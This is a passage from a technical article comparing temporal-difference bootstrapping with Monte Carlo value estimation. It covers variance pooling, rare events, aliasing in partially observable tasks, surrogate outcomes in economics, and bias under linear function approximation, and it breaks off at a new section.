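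With a horizon of 120 steps, TD's mean squared error for the value of a starting state was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. The width of the chain suggests roughly this ratio, because if episodes start evenly across five states and soon mix, about a fifth of the episodes that reach any later state began in a particular starting state. The measured errors matched the theoretical limit almost perfectly. Results also agreed with the theory in a version with backward moves, which let episodes revisit states.

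TD's error in estimating the *advantage* of one starting state over another, meaning the difference between their values, was up to 100 times smaller than Monte Carlo's. Monte Carlo's error grew in proportion to the horizon, while TD's stayed flat. Beyond a horizon of 20, TD estimated the difference more accurately than it estimated either value.

In a different family of chains, each starting state leads along its own path, and the paths merge only at step $H$ of 20. As $H$ approaches 20, the ratio of the two methods' errors rises to 1 and the benefit of bootstrapping disappears. At $H=20$, the two methods produce identical estimates. With ten equally common starts and the same amount of randomness at each step, the formula gives $C(s)$ = 0.25 + 0.75/10 = 0.325 when the separate paths take up a quarter of the episode, and 0.75 + 0.25/10 = 0.775 when they take up three quarters.

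### Why differences are easier than values

The advantage matters because a learner that has to choose between two actions only needs to know which is better, and by how much. (A starting state in Cheikhi and Russo's theory can equally well be a situation together with the first action taken there, so their results cover this case.)

In the shop, TD estimates the difference between two designs $i$ and $j$ as

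$$\hat V(i)-\hat V(j)=(\text{click rate}_i-\text{click rate}_j)\times\hat V(\text{checkout})$$

If the estimated purchase rate is 6% when the true rate is 5%, bootstrapping overestimates the value of both designs by a fifth but still ranks the better one higher. When the click rates are equal, the error in the purchase rate cancels completely from the comparison. Monte Carlo errors don't cancel this way, because each design's sales come from different customers, and chance variation in one group is independent of chance variation in the other.

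Suppose one design has a click rate of 12% and another 10%. The true difference in value is 0.001. With 1,000 visitors per design, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.0033 for Monte Carlo and 0.0007 for TD. The true difference is therefore about a third of the standard error with Monte Carlo and about 1.4 times the standard error with TD.

The general formula behind this, from Cheikhi and Russo's proof, is that $n$ times TD's mean squared error for the difference between $s$ and $s'$ tends to

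$$\sum_{u}\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[N(u)\mid S_0=s]-\mathbb{E}[N(u)\mid S_0=s']\right)^2\sigma^2(u)}{\mathbb{E}[N(u)]}$$

Any later state $u$ that episodes from both starts visit equally often drops out of the sum, however noisy it is.

They turned this into a bound that depends on how soon the two sets of episodes cross. Imagine pairing every episode from $s$ with an episode from $s'$, as favourably as possible, while leaving the probabilities of each set alone. The *trajectory crossing time* $H(s,s')$ is the expected number of steps before the two episodes in a pair have visited some state in common. They don't have to be there at the same moment. One of Cheikhi and Russo's examples has two paths that never occupy the same state simultaneously until the episode ends, yet cross after two steps. The bound is

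$$\lim_{n\to\infty} n\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{TD's error for the difference})^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2\,\sigma^2_{\max}}{\min(p_s,p_{s'})}\,H(s,s')$$

where $\sigma^2_{\max}$ is the largest one-step variance and $p_s$ is the probability that an episode visits $s$. For Monte Carlo they proved a lower bound in which the expected remaining length of the episode stands in place of the crossing time, provided that no episode visits both states. So if two actions lead back to common ground after three steps of a thousand-step episode, TD's error in comparing them depends on the three steps and Monte Carlo's on the thousand. The bound can be pessimistic about TD, since it ignores pooling that happens before the paths cross.

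### Rare events

Bootstrapping's largest recorded gains involve very rare outcomes. Suppose success takes 20 steps in a row, and each step succeeds half the time and otherwise ends the episode. The chance of success from the first step is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The chance of even one success in 2,000 complete episodes is about 0.2%, so a Monte Carlo estimate from those episodes will almost certainly be zero.

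If 2,000 observations of single steps are spread evenly, each of the 20 steps gets 100. The bootstrapped estimate is the product of the 20 observed frequencies. Each frequency has a standard error of about 10% of its true value, so the product has a standard error of about 47%. This gives a rough but sensible estimate of the probability of a one-in-a-million event that nobody has observed.

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, proved a general version of this for least-squares TD on chains with $n$ states. They measured the *relative variance*, which is the variance divided by the square of the true value. Relative variance matters for rare events because an error of one in a thousand is useless when the event has a one-in-a-million chance. Monte Carlo's relative variance can grow exponentially with $n$, but they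 proved an upper limit proportional to $n^3$ for least-squares TD.

Their test case was a row of states in which the process tends to stay near the middle or near either end, and rarely moves between these places. They estimated how long the process takes to reach an end from each state, and how likely it is to reach the right end before the left. These times can be exponentially long and these probabilities exponentially small. With $10n^3$ single-step observations, or about five million for $n=80$, the measured errors of least-squares TD agreed with the theory and grew more slowly than $n^3$.

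The theorem requires that sequences of reasonably likely moves connect the states, however many states there are, and that long jumps be very unlikely. It also requires enough episodes starting from every state, which is the condition most likely to fail in practice. Cheng and Weare repeated the test with starting points drawn in proportion to the time the process spends in each state, so very few fell between the regions it visits most. The error of least-squares TD then grew exponentially too, and at $n=80$ the data usually did not determine an estimate. Bootstrapping multiplies the frequencies of individual steps, so it fails when some of those steps are missing from the data. In the 20-step example, if all 2,000 episodes start at the bottom, only about one reaches the twelfth step.

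### When Monte Carlo is already the best estimator

The pooling coefficient applies to large data sets. In *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator*, Grünewälder and Obermayer (2009) looked for the most accurate unbiased estimator for data sets of any size.

Their construction relies on the fact that, in a Markov process, once the transition counts are known, the order of the transitions carries no extra information about the transition probabilities. It averages the first-visit Monte Carlo estimate over every set of episodes that would have produced the same counts. The result is the unbiased estimator with the smallest possible variance.

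For example, suppose a state either loops back to itself with a reward of 1 or ends the episode with a reward of 0. Suppose one episode loops twice and the other ends immediately. With a discount $\gamma$, the two returns are $1+\gamma$ and 0, so Monte Carlo estimates the state's value as $(1+\gamma)/2$. The two episodes could have split the same two loops in three ways: two and none, one and one, or none and two. Averaging the Monte Carlo estimate over the three splits gives $(2+\gamma)/3$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.83. With $\gamma=1$, both are 1, because the timing of the rewards doesn't matter without a discount.

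Without discounting, first-visit Monte Carlo is already the best unbiased estimator for a state $s$ if every episode that reaches any later state has passed through $s$ first. Grünewälder and Obermayer call this condition the *Full Information Criterion*. In Cheikhi and Russo's terms, it means that all the couplings are 1. A shop with a single page design meets the criterion, and batch TD and Monte Carlo give the same estimate there.

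They also gave a partial answer for small samples. If no episode can visit the same state twice, batch TD converges to the best unbiased estimator, so its estimate is at least as accurate as first-visit Monte Carlo's after any number of episodes. This requires a mild condition on the rewards, which fixed, normal and binomial rewards all satisfy. The result covers the parcels, the web shop and the layered chain without backward moves, but not the five-state random walk, because the walker can step back.

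Where episodes can revisit states, batch TD is usually biased even though the Markov property holds. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin until it comes up tails and scores a point for each head. Whether she is about to make her first toss or has just thrown a head, she will score one more point on average. After a single game with three heads, TD gives both situations the same estimate, 3. But "has just thrown a head" gets an estimate only if the game has at least one head. Such games average two heads, so TD's estimate for that situation is on average twice the true value. Monte Carlo counts only the heads after the first, so its estimate averages 1, which is correct. TD's bias shrinks exponentially as the number of games grows. With few episodes, though, either method can be more accurate, and Grünewälder and Obermayer give examples of both.

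### What neural networks change

The theory so far depends on different episodes reaching exactly the same state. Cheikhi and Russo point out that the designer can easily prevent this by accident. If the shop records the state as "at the checkout, having come from design 37", the description is accurate, but no two designs share a later state. Every coupling is then 1, and TD becomes Monte Carlo. A language model's state has the same property because it is normally the whole text so far.

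*GAS* (2026) makes a similar criticism of learners that choose actions with a sequence model. These models take up to 20 past steps as input along with the current state, which removes much of their ability to combine parts of different episodes.

In continuous or high-dimensional problems, two trajectories hardly ever pass through exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path almost never does. When paths don't cross, bootstrapping can carry information from one trajectory to another only if the value function gives similar values to nearby states.

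But a network that generalises in this way also helps Monte Carlo. Suppose the shop's 100 designs combine 10 headlines with 10 layouts, and the two effects add. A regression on the observed sales then has 19 numbers to fit instead of 100, and the variance of each Monte Carlo estimate falls to 19% of what it was, without bootstrapping. TD's 5.5% is still better, but the gap is much narrower than when Monte Carlo estimated each design separately. If the effects don't add, the regression still reduces variance but introduces approximation error.

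Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested how far generalisation can replace bootstrapping in *stitching*, which means solving a new task by combining parts of episodes that never occurred together in training. Their agents picked up boxes on a grid and carried them to target squares. In one set of tasks, the agents trained on moves between adjacent quarters of a 6 × 6 board and were tested on moves to the diagonally opposite quarter. The two halves of a diagonal move meet in a quarter that the agent knows, so bootstrapping ought to help most here.

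With one box, a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values by bootstrapping, was almost perfect in training and on the test, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse on the test than in training. But DQN did worse as the number of boxes rose, and with four it never succeeded on the test. It often put one box down early, on the way to the far quarter, which produced an arrangement that had not occurred in training.

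The other set of tasks had no shared midpoint. In the main version, one of three boxes always started on its target during training, but in the test the agent had to move all three. Both bootstrapped and Monte Carlo methods did fairly well, scoring only slightly lower in the test than in training, except for a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which performed poorly, probably because it explored badly. Replacing the critic with a much larger network reduced the drop for both kinds of method, and overall this made more difference than the choice between bootstrapping and Monte Carlo.

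This is good evidence that stitching doesn't require bootstrapping, but weaker evidence about accuracy from limited data, which is the subject of Cheikhi and Russo's theorem. Each agent collected 500 million transitions and learned from its own behaviour, so a bad early estimate could also lead to worse data later. The comparison on the diagonal task also compares DQN with two quite different algorithms rather than with a Monte Carlo version of itself. Bortkiewicz and colleagues note that a small grid with a reward only for complete success is a narrow test.

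Related work from 2026 doesn't settle the question. *QHyer* (2026) describes a sequence model that estimates action values without bootstrapping and still joins parts of different episodes in a simulated maze. However, the maze comparison is a picture of example paths, and an established bootstrapping method also reached the goal. By contrast, *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that, in a sparse-reward grid task, policies trained by Monte Carlo drew the agent toward the goal less reliably than policies trained by TD, even for the goals on which Monte Carlo did best.

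## What does bootstrapping converge to when the state leaves out something that matters?

Bootstrapping helped the web shop because buyers behaved alike at the checkout, whichever design had sent them there. If people who arrive from one design are keener to buy than the rest, the checkout state is aliased, and the bootstrapped estimate can stay wrong however much data arrives, as it did for the parcels from depot A. That wrong estimate is the exact answer to a different problem, and we can work out which one.

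### The values of a fictitious process

The *hidden state* $s$ contains everything that matters for the future, so it has the Markov property. The learner sees only an *observation* $o$, and several hidden states may produce the same one. Such a problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) objected that reinforcement learning theory covered only Markov problems, although in many real tasks the learner has incomplete knowledge of the state. They proposed, among other things, defining the value of a distribution over hidden states.

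The distribution that matters here is $\Pr(s\mid o)$, the share of visits to $o$ in which the hidden state is $s$. (With a discount, later visits count for less.) Given unlimited data, Monte Carlo converges to

$$V_{MC}(o)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid o)\,v(s)$$

where $v(s)$ is the true value of the hidden state under the policy. This is the true average return over the situations behind the observation. Someone who sees only $o$ can't make a prediction with a lower expected squared error.

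Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, worked out the corresponding answer for TD(0). With the policy's choice of actions already averaged in, it is

$$V_{TD}(o)=\bar r(o)+\gamma\sum_{o'}\bar P(o'\mid o)\,V_{TD}(o')$$

$$\bar r(o)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid o)\,r(s),\qquad \bar P(o'\mid o)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid o)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\Pr(o'\mid s')$$

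Here $r(s)$ is the average reward on leaving $s$. The first line is the equation batch TD(0) solves on a finite data set, with long-run frequencies in place of observed ones. More data brings the fitted model closer to $\bar P$ and $\bar r$, but not closer to the real process.

Allen and colleagues call the process that $\bar P$ and $\bar r$ describe the *effective MDP*. It is a Markov process whose states are the observations. A simulation of it draws a hidden state from $\Pr(s\mid o)$, takes one step in the real environment, and records the new observation $o'$. It then discards the hidden state, draws a new one from $\Pr(s\mid o')$, and repeats. Each step occurs with the right frequency, but the steps can combine into episodes that never happen in the real environment.

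Monte Carlo therefore learns the real process's values averaged over the hidden states, whereas TD(0) learns the values of a process that has itself been averaged over those states.

### A cue that the corridor forgets

The T-maze is a small test of memory. In the version that Allen and colleagues analysed, the agent starts on a blue or a red square with equal probability. It walks along a corridor of five squares that all look alike and reaches a junction, where it must go up or down. Suppose the upper arm gives a reward of 1 after a blue start and 0 after a red one, the lower arm does the reverse, and rewards are not discounted. The policy goes up with probability 2/3 whatever the starting colour.

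The true values of the starting squares are then 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for red, and Monte Carlo converges to them.

For TD(0), start at the junction. Half of the visits there follow a blue start, so

$$V(\text{junction})=\tfrac12\times\tfrac23+\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac12$$

Four of the five corridor squares lead to another corridor square and the fifth leads to the junction, so

$$V(\text{corridor})=\tfrac45V(\text{corridor})+\tfrac15V(\text{junction})=\tfrac12$$

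Both coloured squares lead to the corridor with no reward on the way. TD(0) therefore gives 1/2 for blue and 1/2 for red.

The estimates for the corridor and the junction are correct as averages. Only the coloured squares have the wrong values, even though they are the two places where the learner can see everything it needs. Aliasing in one part of a problem can therefore cause errors in the estimates for another part that has no aliasing.

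The value learned for an observation also depends on how often each situation behind it occurs. Suppose nine episodes in ten start on blue. The junction's value becomes 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63, and TD(0) gives both colours that value. The estimate for red is now further from its true value of 1/3, even though the red episodes have not changed.

We can trace where such an error enters. Let $m(o,o')$ be the true average return from $o'$ on the occasions when the learner came there directly from $o$. Subtracting the Monte Carlo answer from the TD(0) answer gives

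$$V_{TD}(o)-V_{MC}(o)=\gamma\sum_{o'}\bar P(o'\mid o)\Big\{\big[V_{MC}(o')-m(o,o')\big]+\big[V_{TD}(o')-V_{MC}(o')\big]\Big\}$$

The first bracket is new error, which comes from treating arrivals from $o$ like all other arrivals at $o'$, and the second is inherited error. In the T-maze, new error appears only when the agent steps off the coloured square, where it is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6 for blue. An extra square before the blue one would add no new error but would inherit the whole −1/6. New errors can also accumulate. Even if none is larger than $\varepsilon$, the undiscounted total can reach $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps left in the fictitious process.

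The first bracket is zero whenever the previous observation adds nothing to the prediction from $o'$, so a learner can miss a lot without harm. For example, visitors at a checkout differ in income, patience and how much they want the product, and the shop sees none of this. TD(0) still has no bias as long as the same mixture of people reaches the checkout under every design. Allen and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that the problem is equivalent to an ordinary Markov one if the hidden situations behind an observation always arise in the same proportions, whatever came before.

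With a lambda-return, the fictitious process keeps the real hidden state with probability $\lambda$ at each step and redraws it with probability $1-\lambda$. In the T-maze the hidden state must be kept at six arrivals, five in the corridor and one at the junction, so the estimate for blue is $\tfrac12+\tfrac16\lambda^6$. With $\lambda=0.5$ that is 0.503, almost the same as with TD(0). Even $\lambda=0.9$ gives only 0.589, about halfway from 1/2 to 2/3. The effect can also appear in control algorithms. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that Q-learning, which bootstraps after one step, often does poorly on partially observable tasks, while sarsa($\lambda$), a related algorithm that puts more weight on the total reward, often does very well.

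### One unusual design in the web shop

Cheikhi and Russo warn that TD is biased in their web shop example if a visitor's chance of buying at the checkout depends strongly on which design they saw.

As before, 10% of the visitors to each design click through, and 5% of those buy. But suppose that design 37 states the delivery charge on the first page, so the people who click have already accepted the full price, and 8% of them buy. The true value of design 37 is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.0080. The checkout's purchase rate over all visitors is

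$$\frac{99\times5\%+1\times8\%}{100}=5.03\%$$

so TD estimates design 37 at 0.1 × 0.0503 = 0.00503. That is too low by 0.00297 with a thousand visitors, and by the same amount on average with a billion. The other 99 designs hardly suffer. Their estimates rise from 0.00500 to 0.00503. When an unusual situation shares a state with many ordinary ones, almost all of the damage falls on the unusual one.

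Monte Carlo has no bias here, but it has much more variance. With $n$ visitors per design, the mean squared errors for design 37 are approximately

$$\text{Monte Carlo: }\frac{0.008\times0.992}{n}=\frac{0.00794}{n},\qquad \text{TD: }0.00297^2+\frac{0.000275}{n}$$

They are equal when

$$n=\frac{0.00794-0.000275}{0.00297^2}\approx 870$$

| Visitors per design | Typical error, Monte Carlo | Typical error, TD |
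|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0089 | 0.0034 |
| 300 | 0.0051 | 0.0031 |
| 870 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0030 |

With 100 visitors per design, bootstrapping's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is still less than half of Monte Carlo's, even though only Monte Carlo converges to the right value. A wrong state is therefore not a sufficient reason to give up bootstrapping. The choice depends on how large the bias is compared with the noise that bootstrapping removes. Mean squared error includes the square of the bias, so the number of visitors at which the two methods break even is sensitive to the size of the bias. If design 37's buyers bought at 6% instead of 8%, Monte Carlo would need about 5,800 visitors per design to catch up.

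Accuracy in this sense may not be what the shop wants, however, if it has to choose between design 37 and an ordinary one. Both have the same true click rate, and TD picks whichever happened to get more clicks, so it is equally likely to pick either design at any sample size. Monte Carlo, with 1,000 visitors to each, picks design 37 about 80% of the time. The shared checkout estimate cancels out of TD's comparison, as it did when the Markov property held, but here that removes the only real difference between the two designs.

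The bias does more harm when a design gets more clicks but a smaller share of them lead to purchases. If design 37 has a misleading headline, so that 12% click but only 3% of those buy, its true value is 0.0036, the lowest of the 100. TD's estimate tends to 0.0060, the highest, so more data makes the shop more confident in choosing the worst design.

### The same assumption in medicine and economics

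A cancer trial may have to report before enough patients have died to compare survival, so doctors look at tumour size instead. Statisticians call such a stand-in a *surrogate*, and Cheikhi and Russo point out that TD uses the click in the same way. Prentice gave a formal criterion for a good surrogate in 1989. Once the surrogate $S$ is known, the outcome $Y$ must be independent of the treatment $W$:

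$$W\perp Y\mid S$$

The bootstrapping equation relies on the Markov property for this same step, with the earlier state as the treatment, the next state as the surrogate and the return as the outcome.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) builds an estimator on this criterion for cases where no single data set records both the treatment and the late outcome. An experiment records who got the treatment and their early outcomes. A second data set, on other people, records early and late outcomes but not the treatment. The second set is used to predict the late outcome from the early ones, $\mu(s)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s]$, and the estimated effect is the difference in average $\mu(S)$ between the treated and untreated people in the experiment. (The full method also uses people's characteristics from before the treatment.) This is a bootstrapped target, with one step of real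 data followed by a prediction learned from other data. Besides a properly randomised treatment and Prentice's criterion, the method needs *comparability*, which means that early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both data sets.

If comparability holds but the criterion fails, the true effect minus the estimate tends to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\mu(S,1)-\mu(S,0)\big)\,\frac{\rho(S)(1-\rho(S))}{\rho(1-\rho)}\right]$$

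Here $\mu(s,1)$ and $\mu(s,0)$ are the average outcomes of treated and untreated people with surrogate value $s$, $\rho$ is the share of people treated, and $\rho(s)$ is the share treated among people with surrogate value $s$. Suppose two shop designs are equally common and both have a 10% click rate, but their purchase rates are 8% and 5%. The fraction is then 1 at every value of $s$, and the formula gives 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, which is the entire true difference.

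Athey and colleagues also derive how much precision the criterion buys when it does hold. For a sample of $N$ people, the lowest achievable variance falls by $1/N$ times

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2(S)\,\frac{\rho(S)(1-\rho(S))}{\rho^2(1-\rho)^2}\right]$$

where $\sigma^2(s)$ is the variance of the outcome among people with surrogate value $s$. The factor $\rho(S)(1-\rho(S))$ appears in both formulas. It is large when treated and untreated people end up with the same surrogate values, and zero when the surrogate gives away who was treated. Overlap between the groups is what allows pooling, and it is also what lets the bias in.

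Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, using randomised data from Riverside. The programme raised average employment there by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They hid the late Riverside outcomes and predicted them from the early ones, with a rule fitted to 13,725 people in three other places. With six quarters of early data, the estimate was 6.1 points with a standard error of 0.6, whereas assuming that the average effect over those quarters would last gave 11.7 points. With one quarter, the estimate was 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3. The small standard error makes this estimate look precise, but it is too low by a factor of about six, because the first quarter leaves out most of what the programme changed. A direct check confirmed this. With up to three quarters of data, knowing who had been in the programme still helped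 to predict long-run employment.

Surrogates commonly fail when the treatment also affects the outcome through something they don't measure. Smaller classes, for example, may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores miss. Measuring more early outcomes helps. Athey and colleagues suggest doing this for a clickbait advert that attracts clicks without creating interest. Time spent on the site would be a useful second measure there.

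But a surrogate can also fail when the treatment's entire effect passes through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) considers an unobserved cause that affects both early and late outcomes. For example, people with more free time use an app more this week and are more likely to be using it next year. Estimates from historical data then overstate how much an extra hour of use this week raises the chance of use next year, and a product change that raises early use may even lower retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses the same problem.

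The people in the historical data may also have continued to receive treatment. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that these later treatments raise the long-term outcome, and the surrogate index attributes the increase to the early measurements, so it overestimates the effect of a new treatment. In reinforcement learning terms, the predictions at the later states are for a different policy from the one being evaluated.

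The direction of the error therefore depends on its cause. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared surrogate estimates with the actual long-run results of nine randomised trials in development economics. The surrogate estimates were too low with every method they tried, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, which they attribute partly to missing surrogates. The standard errors of the surrogate estimates were about half the size of those for the long-run results.

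Online platforms often face this problem because they test a change for a week or two but care about its effects over the next year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from such companies. The participants expected predictions fitted to historical data to be biased but still found them useful, and they thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

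The exceptions resemble the misleading headline. Facebook switched off some of the quality terms in its ranking, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A surrogate can also stop being predictive once people optimize for it. For example, use after seven days may predict use after sixty until a team starts sending a notification every seventh day.

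Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that the reassuring evidence comes from an unrepresentative sample of tests. Companies usually end a test early when its effect is very large in either direction, so such effects are underrepresented among the long tests that could expose a bad surrogate. The intervals around surrogate estimates don't reveal a bad surrogate either, because they measure noise but not bias, as with the interval around the one-quarter estimate from Riverside.

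### What a richer state costs

The natural remedy is to add the missing information to the state. In the T-maze, one remembered bit is enough. With states such as "corridor, started on blue", both methods converge to 2/3 and 1/3.

The learner seldom knows in advance which bit to keep, so a common substitute is to add the last few observations to the state. This can fail completely if the history is even one observation too short. At the junction, the coloured square is six steps back. A learner that remembers the previous five observations remembers only corridor, so it still values the junction at 1/2. TD(0) passes that value back to the start, and the estimate for blue remains exactly 1/2. Remembering a sixth observation corrects it.

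Remembering more of the history also requires more data. With ten possible observations at each step, there are a million histories of length six, and each needs its own data. Allen and colleagues note that the computation and memory required grow exponentially with the length of the history. They instead train a compact memory, using the difference between estimates at two values of $\lambda$ as the training signal for what it should keep.

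Even when extra information is easy to record, adding it to the state gives up some of the gain from bootstrapping. Recording the visitor's design at the checkout removes the bias for design 37 but, as before, turns TD into Monte Carlo. One compromise is to group the designs into ten families of ten and record only the family. In a shop where every design's buyers behave alike, this raises the pooling coefficient from 0.055 to 0.045 + 0.955 × 0.1 = 0.14. Monte Carlo would then still need about seven times as many visitors as TD, down from 18 times. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learner should weigh this bias against the gain from pooling when it has to find its own representation from data.

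How much detail the state should include also depends on how much data there is. An unnecessary distinction adds variance, which shrinks as data accumulates, while a missing one adds bias that more data doesn't remove. Even a shop that knew about design 37 might do well to wait for more data before giving it a separate checkout state. With a separate state, TD's estimate for that design is the same as Monte Carlo's, and with fewer than about 870 visitors per design, that estimate is further from the truth, on average, than the one from the shared state.

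## What if the state is complete but the model cannot represent the true values?

Suppose the shop records everything relevant about each visitor but predicts sales from two or three of those facts with a simple formula. There is no aliasing, but the formula may still be unable to produce the right values, which is approximation error. To fix this, the shop needs a more flexible formula, not more information about each visitor.

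With the same restricted model and unlimited data, Monte Carlo and TD(0) generally settle on different answers, and TD(0)'s can be far worse.

### A backup followed by a projection

The theory is clearest for linear models, $V(s)=\phi(s)^\top w$, the same form that least-squares TD uses. If there are many states and few features, the model can represent only a small part of all possible lists of values. Let $d(s)$ be the share of time that the process spends in state $s$, and measure the distance between two lists of values by

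$$\|V-v\|^2=\sum_s d(s)\,(V(s)-v(s))^2$$

The *projection* $\Pi$ replaces any list of values with the closest one that the model can represent. It is a least-squares regression that gives more weight to frequently visited states.

Monte Carlo regresses on the returns, whose averages are the true values, so with unlimited data it converges to

$$V_{MC}=\Pi v$$

By definition, no other choice of weights has a smaller error in this measure.

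TD(0) regresses on targets made from its own predictions. Replacing each prediction with its expected target gives the *backup* $r+\gamma PV$, where $r$ lists the expected rewards and $P$ the transition probabilities. The model usually can't represent the backup exactly, so the regression projects it. TD(0) stops changing, on average, when a backup followed by a projection returns the predictions it started from:

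$$V_{TD}=\Pi\,(r+\gamma P V_{TD})$$

This is the *projected Bellman equation*. If every state has its own weight, the projection changes nothing and the solution is the true value function. Otherwise, Monte Carlo applies the projection to the true values, while TD(0) applies the same projection to a backup of values that are already wrong.

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that TD learning with a linear model converges to the solution of this equation with probability one. (For other values of $\lambda$, the lambda-return replaces the one-step target.) The proof requires data from one long run of the process itself. Under that condition, a backup shrinks the distance between any two lists of predictions to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, and a projection can't increase that distance. Repeating the two steps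 therefore leads to a single point. The proof doesn't show that this point is the best fit to the true values.

### A chain fitted with a single number

Consider an episode that passes through states 1 to $N$ in order and then ends. The undiscounted reward is −1 on leaving state 1, +1 on leaving state $N$, and 0 in between. The true value of state 1 is −1 + 1 = 0, and every other state has a true value of 1. Suppose the model can only predict one constant $c$ for all states.

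Monte Carlo averages the $N$ returns, one of which is 0 and the rest 1:

$$c_{MC}=\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For TD(0), the TD errors must add up to zero. The first step has an error of $-1+c-c=-1$. Each of the middle steps has an error of $0+c-c=0$, whatever $c$ is. The last step has an error of $1-c$, because the prediction after the end is 0. So

$$-1+(1-c)=0,\qquad c_{TD}=0$$

TD(0) is right about state 1 and wrong by 1 about all the others. The root-mean-square errors over the $N$ states are

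$$\text{Monte Carlo: }\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{N},\qquad \text{TD(0): }\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}}$$

and their ratio is exactly $\sqrt N$. With 100 states, Monte Carlo predicts 0.99 with a typical error of 0.0995, and TD(0) predicts 0 with a typical error of 0.995. Nothing in the chain is random, so more episodes would change neither answer.

The reason is that $c$ cancels from every TD error except the last. The sum is the total reward for the episode minus $c$, so TD(0) fits the return from the starting state and ignores the returns from all the others. The lambda-return restores some of their influence. It gives

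$$c=1-\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda^N}$$

which is very close to $\lambda$ when the chain is long.

A model with a single constant treats all states alike, so its fitted value is the same as under aliasing. The fictitious process from the last section, with one observation for all $N$ states, also has a value of 0. But here the learner observes which state it is in. If the model gets a second parameter just for state 1, TD(0) converges to the correct values, 0 for that state and 1 for the rest.

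The original counterexample of this kind is from Bertsekas (1995), in *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*. His process counts down from state 50 to 0 with a cost at each step, and the model predicts the total remaining cost from state $i$ as $iw$, a straight line through zero. In one version, leaving state 50 costs −49 and every later step costs 1. The true remaining cost is then $i$ for every state up to 49, and 0 for state 50. Monte Carlo fits this well, apart from state 50, with

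$$w_{MC}=\frac{\sum_i i\,v(i)}{\sum_i i^2}=\frac{40{,}425}{42{,}925}=0.94$$

TD(0) weights the cost of each single step by the feature of the state where it occurs:

$$w_{TD}=\frac{\sum_i i\,g_i}{\sum_i i}=\frac{1{,}225-2{,}450}{1{,}275}=-0.96$$

where $g_i$ is the cost of leaving state $i$. For state 49, the true remaining cost is 49, Monte Carlo predicts about 46, and TD(0) predicts about −47. A single unusual step at the top of the chain has reversed the sign of every prediction. Bertsekas chose the costs to produce this result, and he also reported that Tesauro's backgammon program performed better when trained with small values of $\lambda$ than with large ones.

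### How large can the penalty be?

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bounded the damage in terms of the error of the best fit:

$$\|V_{TD(\lambda)}-v\|\;\le\;\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\|\Pi v-v\|$$

For TD(0), the distance from $V_{TD}$ to the true values $v$ is at most its distance to the best fit $\Pi v$ plus the distance from $\Pi v$ to $v$. The first of these is at most $\gamma\|V_{TD}-v\|$, because $V_{TD}$ and $\Pi v$ are the projected backups of $V_{TD}$ and $v$. Rearranging shows that the error of $V_{TD}$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error of the best fit.

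A footnote in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter version. The error of the best fit is at right angles to everything the model can represent, so Pythagoras's theorem can replace the plain sum of distances. The factor is then

$$\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{\sqrt{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma-2\lambda\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the two factors are as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Original factor | Tighter factor |
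|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.95 | 5.95 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 100 is therefore very pessimistic. Even the tighter factor is for the worst combination of rewards and features. For TD(0), it grows roughly with the square root of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead matter. This resembles the chain's $\sqrt N$, although the bound doesn't cover the chain because the chain has no discount.

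The factor also multiplies the smallest error the model can achieve, which may be very small. If the model can represent the true values exactly, that error is zero and every $\lambda$ gives the correct answer. The bound assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the noise that bootstrapping removes. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy thought the bound strongly suggested that higher values of $\lambda$ would be more accurate in the limit, but they noted that learning was often faster with lower values in experiments.

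### Errors that leak through walls

Neural networks have far more capacity than a straight line, but they tend to give nearby inputs similar values. This is a problem where the true values change abruptly. On a map, a point on one side of a wall may be next to a large reward, while a point just across the wall can't reach it.

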